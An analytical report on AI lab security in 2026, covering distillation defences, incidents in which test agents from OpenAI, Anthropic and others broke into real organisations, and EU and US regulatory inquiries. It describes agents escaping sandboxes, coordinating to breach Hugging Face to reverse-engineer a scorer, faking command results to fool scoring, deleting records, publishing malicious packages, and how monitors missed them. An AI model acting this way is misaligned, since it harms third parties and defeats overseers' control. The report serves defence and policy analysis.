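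If a firm secretly altered its answers to suspected distillers, an honest customer it wrongly suspected would pay full price for worse answers without knowing why. Wrongly suspecting 0.1% of 10 million customers would affect 10,000 people. Distillers may be more likely to notice than those customers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes Chinese companies testing answer quality to detect such countermeasures. A fairer policy would be to alter answers secretly only after confirming a campaign, and to ask customers who merely look suspicious to verify their identity.

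Watermarks could help a provider prove that its model was copied, though they do not prevent distillation. The provider slightly favours certain words in a pattern that readers don't notice, and a student model trained on enough of the text may learn the same pattern. The provider still has to show that the student learned it from the provider's model and not from watermarked text on the web. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) tested a related idea, replacing about one token in ten at random. This protected the settings that control how a model chooses words, a much narrower task than preventing distillation, and the researchers warned that it could make answers worse.

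Bans work immediately but rarely for long, because resellers replace the accounts. Bans also cut off the students and programmers who use the same reseller. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. This sharing should help when a campaign moves from one provider to another.

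The most effective defence is not to sell access through an API. Lambert points out that a firm could restrict a model to its own products if it considered distillation an extreme risk, but doubts that any leading developer would give up the API business. US export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the government lifted at the end of June 2026, probably prevented distillation of those models for a while, but Uren notes that they did so by keeping almost everyone from using the models.

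### How much distillation matters

The firms and the US government see distillation as a security threat as well as a commercial one. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. According to ASIS International, a White House memo in April warned that distillers could deliberately remove security protections. Anthropic also thinks distillation undermines export controls on advanced chips, because a company short of chips can use an American firm's computing power to produce its training data.

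Critics respond that distillation is an ordinary technique. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and many also train on text from other companies' models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless and a double standard. The ministry also said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI firms themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media companies over their training material.

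The charge of hypocrisy has some force, but it does not answer the complaint about fake accounts. Training on a model with its owner's permission is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names to do it. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study from a US think tank, bases the distinction on whether the distillation is authorised. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, made much the same distinction in July, when he defended legitimate distillation but objected to large-scale covert campaigns, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

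Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence about who ran the campaigns. Anthropic says it identified the firms through network addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be strong evidence if Anthropic published it, but the details could help distillers avoid detection. SCSP treats the numbers as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter export controls.

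The government's advisory gives the accusation some support, but at least one part of it is hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either American model came out. Later updates to R1 and V3 might explain part of the discrepancy, but both American models came out after mid-2025. The mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details, though it does not show that the whole accusation is wrong.

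The effect on Chinese models is even less certain, because the amount of data a company collects does not show how much its model improved. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, but they base this largely on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax could have obtained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens from Claude, a substantial amount given that a comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

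Lambert still doubts that distillation is crucial. A student model can learn a new skill faster by starting with a stronger model's answers, but much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model has to practise on its own attempts. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that distillation matters less as developers do more of this training. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that data from frontier models is a useful starting point but does not think it is the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent developers that lack the data of a large technology company.

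Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. In July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The September advisory repeated the claim. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Kimi K3, which Moonshot opened to customers about two weeks after the US lifted its controls on Fable. Kratsios and Lambert could both be right, since Moonshot might have collected Fable's answers without gaining much from them.

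Comparing the best American and Chinese models does not show how much distillation helped the Chinese developers. On the index SCSP uses, which combines more than 50 tests, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. It then grew to about 9 by November 2025, although the agencies believe distillation continued throughout that year. The gap might have grown even more without distillation. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied data, which only the Chinese developers could do.

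The accusation that companies used deception to collect Claude's answers on a large scale therefore has better support than the claim that their progress depends on those answers. The difference matters when a firm decides how much to inconvenience its customers. Linking accounts and banning obvious fraud are worthwhile even if distillation helps competitors only modestly, but hiding useful features or secretly giving people worse answers is harder to justify unless the benefit to competitors is large.

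US policy has moved slowly. Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation when Osmonbekov (2026) examined them in June. Uren reports that the government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist that month but held back to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to consider in April, would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian distillers and consider sanctions. Congress had not passed it by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged it to do so.

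A bipartisan bill from October would do more to help security teams directly. It would have NIST develop guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the US uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

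## When a firm's own models attack systems

Until 2026, firms mostly assumed that attackers would be people, possibly using AI tools. That changed after OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic now lists two dangers alongside weight theft: its own models hacking their way out of its systems, and someone using an AI model to break in.

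### Why a firm's own models are a threat

When AI agents write software or run experiments, they execute code on the firm's research computers and hold credentials for the services they need. This gives them an insider's access. The best ones also have a professional hacker's skills, so they combine the advantages of the two kinds of attacker in RAND's OC3 class.

Many controls on human insiders don't work on AI agents. A firm cannot deter an agent with the threat of prison or check with its previous employers. The firm may also run thousands of copies of one model, so a flaw in the model's training can affect all of them at once.

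Agents also act faster than staff can review their actions. Reviewing the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline at one minute each would take about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune, but a failure does little to stop an agent, which can immediately try something else.

A model that behaves better on average is not necessarily safer to run. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far, meaning that it came closest to acting as its developers intended. But the model was also better at working around restrictions, and people supervised it less than earlier models.

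### The OpenAI incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents could still install software through an internal service, using a shared login. They used this service to exchange messages, and later exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

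An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
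|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for each other during training and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software service | Staff investigated an alert but let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Nothing until 19 July |
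| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing until 19 July |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's research systems | Staff investigated a new alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The alert on 27 June was probably the best opportunity to intervene. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found the agents' improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, it fixed the flaws it knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were cooperating.

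OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

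The agents found users' credentials already exposed on the internet, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging, along with some private data and four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

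Hugging Face found no sign that the attackers had tampered with its public models and datasets or the software it distributes. Fortune reports that whenever the agents sent a potentially destructive command to the company's cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

The agents went further into OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July. In one test, a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The same day, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created network connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

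**Finding the source.** Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July and announced the breach three days later, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked the breach to its own models on 20 July, 12 days after the agents had regained internet access. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and its investigators had seen the name of an OpenAI server. If the companies had compared this evidence on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before the agents read its secrets.

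### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to its technical timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues found a somewhat different motive in the agents' written reasoning. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate a correct answer to any task. But they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

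Under both explanations, the likely goal was a high score, and OpenAI's figures support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some may be impossible, but these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers in unintended ways.

The outside investigation has important limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They could not run the main model themselves, and they relied heavily on AI to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not examine the July 19 intrusion or assess OpenAI's fixes, so OpenAI is the only public source on both.

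### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to The State of AI.

Anthropic's first search missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity. Its September assessment describes the four incidents:

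| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in PyPI, a public library of Python code, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |
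| Unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, but stopped when it concluded that they were real |

The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet, so Claude did not have to break out of anything to reach it. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued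 their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had coordinated with other agents, hidden their actions or pursued goals of their own.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The rate for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 was about 30%, which is still too high to rely on them. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

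The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case on 4 August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, CNN reported. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents involving agents across the major AI firms, so more cases seem likely to emerge.

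### Securing test environments

Firms often protect customer-facing systems more carefully than research systems. Hacking tests need at least as much protection as customer-facing systems, because they run very capable models without the usual safeguards. When OpenAI restored the instructions and software controls from its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. A firm has to turn off some of these safeguards to measure a model's full ability, so the test environment has to provide the missing protection.

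OpenAI now runs high-risk code in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that limit access to the real machine they run on. Two independent sets of network controls restrict what each virtual machine can reach. OpenAI also locked away the model behind most of the attack and stopped using it for training or research.

Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test. It now asks testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is isolated. This check would probably have exposed the mistake behind its four incidents.

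The same check would not have revealed the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. To look for such flaws, Anthropic wants partners to have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox with no internet connection. Ideally, someone outside the team that built the sandbox should run both checks, since the builders may repeat their own mistakes.

Anthropic also wants testers to make sure that tasks are solvable and to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone leaves a connection open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

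OpenAI's agents shared a login, which made it harder to trace an action to one agent or cut that agent off. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work in early July. A firm can instead give each agent its own credential and extend just-in-time access from staff to agents, though this would not fix a flaw in the service that the credential gives access to.

Anthropic had mostly reviewed a sample of test transcripts after the tests ended, so some intrusions went unnoticed for months. Its new monitor works in real time and can block a suspicious action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

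OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behaviour. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. That rule addresses the failure on 27 June, when the alert worked but staff let the test continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it expanded this monitoring after studying the attack, so this does not show how well the monitoring would catch a different attack.

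Monitors that rely on an agent's account can also be wrong. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which OpenAI's agents had faked the results of some commands, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI says none of the such attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with this finding unless the monitors use a different record. Firms therefore also need network logs that agents cannot alter.

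### Could a model steal its own weights?

These incidents show that models can gain unauthorised access to real systems, and that they may do so to complete a task or improve a score. None of the accounts describes a model copying out its own weights or another model's, and they are not evidence that a model wanted to escape or could have moved a frontier model's weights past a firm's defences.

OpenAI's incident still matters for weight security because the agents obtained administrator access and hundreds of secrets inside its research environment. OpenAI does not say whether those secrets could have given access to any model weights. Even if they could, the size of the weights would have been an obstacle. The largest transfer whose size OpenAI gives was a 731-megabyte file that the agents brought into its network. A two-terabyte model would be about 2,700 times larger. Limits on outgoing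 data therefore help against a firm's own agents as well as human thieves.

### Ordinary mistakes or a new threat?

Some security specialists think these incidents mainly require familiar security measures. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating systems that run code, limiting permissions and using short-lived credentials. It describes the attackers' speed and autonomy as new, but not their methods. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the warning signs that OpenAI missed.

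OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents conducting an unauthorised offensive, and says defenders can no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction. The company's agents found unknown flaws, shared what they learned and combined weaknesses that might have seemed harmless separately.

The ordinary explanation, a configuration mistake, fits Anthropic's incidents best, since the company believes they would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But isolation cannot solve the whole problem, because many useful agents need internet access and credentials. A configuration mistake also does not explain why a model would knowingly attack a real company.

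Firms should still start with the familiar fixes. A sealed network would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, and stopping the test on 27 June might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But firms that run capable agents also have to add to their threat models an attacker that starts inside the network, can find unknown flaws and may have hundreds of copies working together.

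## Why regulators asked firms to explain their security

Firms choose how much of their security work to publish. In 2026, officials and lawmakers in Brussels and Washington, who had different concerns and very different powers, began asking for more information than the firms had published.

| Who asked | When in 2026 | Whom they asked | Main subject | Legal duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
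| White House Office of the National Cyber Director | April | Large technology companies | The companies' own networks and their readiness for AI-driven attacks | No |
| Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley | April | Nine AI companies | Chinese espionage and theft of weights | No |
| European Commission | August | About 10 AI developers | Model security, outside testing, monitoring | Yes |
| US Federal Trade Commission | October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible violations of consumer protection law | Yes |
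| European Commission | November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Attacks by the firms' own models | Yes |

### What the European Commission asked

The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different kinds of task. These developers have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not force them to show that they were complying until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes informal talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps the new powers for cases where talks are not enough.

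The Commission sent its first formal requests that same month. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in the news outlet Euractiv. On security, the Commission wanted to know:

- how each firm protects its models from hackers, and the computers that hold them from physical attack
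- how it would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model
- what access it gives to outside evaluators
- what it does about the safety improvements those evaluators recommend
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

The Commission also sent the firms guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She told Euractiv that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

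Published accounts differ on when the requests went out. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Mätzler is well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday, but news of the requests had already come out on 26 August. According to an AFP report on the French site Boursorama, Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date.

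Sources also disagree on how many companies received requests. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security or training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq and Nemko Digital write that more than 30 received a separate set of questions about copyright. But Virkkunen told TVN24 that about 10 companies received the security questions and about 20 received the copyright ones. These total roughly 30, so the spokesman's number probably covers both sets.

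Mätzler reports that the Commission titled its letters "Simple request for information". A simple request creates no duty to reply when the Commission is investigating certain finished AI products, but a misleading reply can still lead to a fine. Mondaq reports that for general-purpose models, the Commission can also fine a developer for ignoring a request.

The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the German news agency dpa (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower limit of €7.5 million or 1% for firms that ignore a request, but Mondaq applies the 3% limit to them too. Article 101 of the EU AI Act's 2024 text supports Mondaq, as it lists ignoring a request among the breaches under the 3% limit. A firm with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to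 €100 million under the 1% limit, or €300 million under the 3% limit. The Act's 7% limit applies to banned practices, such as social scoring, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### The duty to secure a model

The security questions come from Article 55 of the Act, which sets extra duties for developers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI among these risks, all of which could become worse if a model were stolen and used without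 its safeguards.

Article 55 does not define "adequate", so developers rely on a voluntary code of practice for the details. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code's cybersecurity demands as extensive. Its Safety and Security chapter asks each firm to state which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outside groups that do not work for a state, and any other attackers the firm expects. The firm then has to choose measures that would stop these attackers and keep those measures in place until it publishes or securely deletes the model's weights.

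The minimum is close to RAND's SL3, which should stop criminal groups and insiders. A firm has to plan for attacks by foreign intelligence services only if it expects them, but a leading American firm could hardly claim that it doesn't expect them. Even the minimum may be hard to meet, since the assessments Mehta reported placed OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3.

The chapter makes an exception for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. It also calls for firms to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that one of their models was involved.

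Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and Meta signed none of it. Meta still has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them. Christoph notes that firms that have not signed the code can expect more requests and more detailed questions.

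### Further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

At first the Commission did not name the companies it had questioned. On 9 October, dpa reported that Virkkunen had confirmed they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. Five days later, at a summit in Dublin, she said the requests covered issues including "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her from Euronews, which linked the requests to attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer. Euronews also reported that the Commission had found the firms' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient.

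The topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin match the August questions, so she may have been describing the same requests. She discussed a separate set of requests in Lisbon the following month. By then the firms had answered the original requests and the Commission was analysing their replies. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

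The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected the EU. It also asked how the firms had since changed their security and risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Finally, it asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If the reports are right, firms may be losing one of their main ways of catching a model that breaks into other systems.

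Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relies on unnamed sources, dates the questions about the incidents to October. Virkkunen's own account, which dates them to November, is better evidence, although the Commission may have approached the firms more than once.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both firms that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the Commission's position on 6 December. The Commission had not found that either firm broke the law.

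If the European Commission opens proceedings and reaches preliminary findings against a firm, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to give the firm at least 21 days to respond in writing before it can impose a fine. The Commission can also close the case without a fine. In an urgent case, it can order temporary measures before proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the EU market. Christoph describes a milder option, where the firm promises specific improvements and the Commission makes the promise legally binding.

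Formal proceedings could also cause a dispute with Washington. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. The Commission can point out that it has also questioned European and Chinese AI developers.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outside organisations during tests. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on sale, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some experts therefore think the Act does not apply to the attacks. But the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

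Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who interpreted the rules more broadly. The official said the Commission would not apply them while a model was inside its test environment, but they would apply if the model got out and affected the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face.

There are good reasons for the exemption. Firms have to test dangerous abilities before release, and might do so less thoroughly if every failure could bring a fine. A firm could also argue that "real-world conditions" means a deliberate test outside a laboratory, not an accidental escape. But the exemption makes most sense when a test affects only the company running it, because a model that breaks into another organisation's systems does the same harm whether or not it is on sale.

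The Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, than over the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol played only a small part. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. It might then focus on how OpenAI manages risk rather than on each model's legal status.

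At least one duty begins before release, because developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission also says it will work with specialist evaluators to assess these models before they reach the EU market (Euronews, 2026), but technology companies dispute that the rules apply that early.

The dispute also affects protection against theft, because if the duty to secure a model began only at release, the Act would not protect a new model in the months before, when a rival might want it most. Signing the code reduces this gap, since its security chapter also covers unreleased weights, but Meta has not signed it.

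Another possible obstacle is that Hugging Face is an American company, so the Commission would have to show how the attack on it affected Europe. The answers to the Commission's November question about which incidents affected the EU could help it decide whether it has a case.

### The American inquiries

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, emailed 11 questions to large technology companies on 23 April 2026 and asked for answers by 1 May. Cybersecurity Dive saw the email but could not find out who had received it, and the White House seems to have sent different questions to different companies.

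The questions Cybersecurity Dive describes are about the companies' networks, not the theft of model weights. The office asked how quickly the companies could find and fix known flaws, whether they used AI to detect attacks, how well they shared threat information, and what the federal government could do to help. The email went out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and White House officials met industry representatives on 28 April to discuss the dangers and opportunities of powerful new models. The office was apparently preparing for a wave of AI-driven attacks rather than checking whether AI firms were keeping their models safe.

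On 29 April, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, asking directly about theft. Banks's office published the letter, which requested written answers to nine questions by 26 May. The senators are lawmakers, not regulators, and neither can fine a company for an unsatisfactory answer, although Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee.

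Besides asking about Chinese nationals, the senators asked whether each company believed it could "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese attackers and, if not, what it would need. They asked how many people had privileged access to the weights and how that number had changed. They also asked what the company would tell the government if it suspected that someone had copied its weights, or that one of its own models had tried to. They asked this almost three months before OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

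In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and planned to subpoena other organisations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

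Consumer protection law is an indirect way to examine model security. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so what a firm has promised about its safeguards matters as much as how good they are. A firm that protected its weights badly but never claimed to protect them well might be harder to pursue than one that exaggerated fairly good security. The FTC could still learn more by demanding documents than senators could by sending a letter, which a company can answer in general terms.

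### Why officials asked

The senators wrote their letter mainly because of espionage. They said that stealing a model's weights is more like stealing a finished AI product than a blueprint, and they expected Chinese hackers to be highly motivated. The Commission also asked about theft, but it did not single out China, and it questioned Chinese firms as well.

Many news reports linked the Commission's August requests to the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), for example, says the requests came after incidents that highlighted the technology's risks. The incidents probably added urgency, but the Commission might well have sent similar requests without them. Its new powers were three weeks old, and about two thirds of the requests concerned copyright, which was unrelated to the attacks. In May, Christoph had suggested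 that the Commission might start by asking every firm that signed the code to show how it was keeping its commitments.

The security questions also closely follow the duties in Article 55. Even the question about AI systems stealing models may not have come from the summer's events, since the senators had asked something similar in April. The incidents explain the November questions much better, because those went only to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the details of what had happened.

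Officials also wanted to depend less on what firms chose to tell them. Before August, the Commission could examine a model only if its developer agreed. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to provide access to Mythos. Anthropic had declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It later offered the agency access, according to Agence Europe.

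After the summer's incidents, Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had received reports from the companies but still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Anthropic, for example, found its first incidents only by searching old test records.

The Commission can choose the questions in a formal request and punish misleading answers, but most of the information still comes from the firms. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Agence Europe reported before August that 40 of the 140 staff in the Commission's AI Office worked on safety,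 and Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has also set up a whistleblower tool, which could bring in information that companies would rather not volunteer.

### Could the answers help a thief?

A complete answer about a firm's security could be very useful to an attacker because it might reveal where the firm stores weights, who can access them and which weaknesses it has not yet fixed. If ten firms send such answers to the same office, a spy who breaks in learns about all of them. Some of the National Cyber Director's questions carried the same risk. The director asked companies to list their most critical systems, explain how they isolate them and describe what would happen if an attacker got in. Cybersecurity Dive thought companies were unlikely to share such details.

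The Commission has rules to protect the information it collects. Outside experts who evaluate a model for it must keep what they learn confidential and follow security procedures throughout their appointment. In formal proceedings, the Commission generally cannot disclose business secrets, and it can limit access to sensitive documents to named lawyers and technical experts who do not work for the firm under investigation. These rules should prevent careless or deliberate disclosure by people who obey them, but they will not stop an intelligence service from breaking into the Commission's computers.

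Regulators would protect firms better by asking for less detail. They can learn a lot from the number of people with access to the weights, the class of attacker the firm aims to stop, and how long its staff took to notice a red team. A thief could not use these facts to work out which machine to attack. If officials need to see network plans or a list of unfixed flaws, they can read them at the firm's offices without taking copies.

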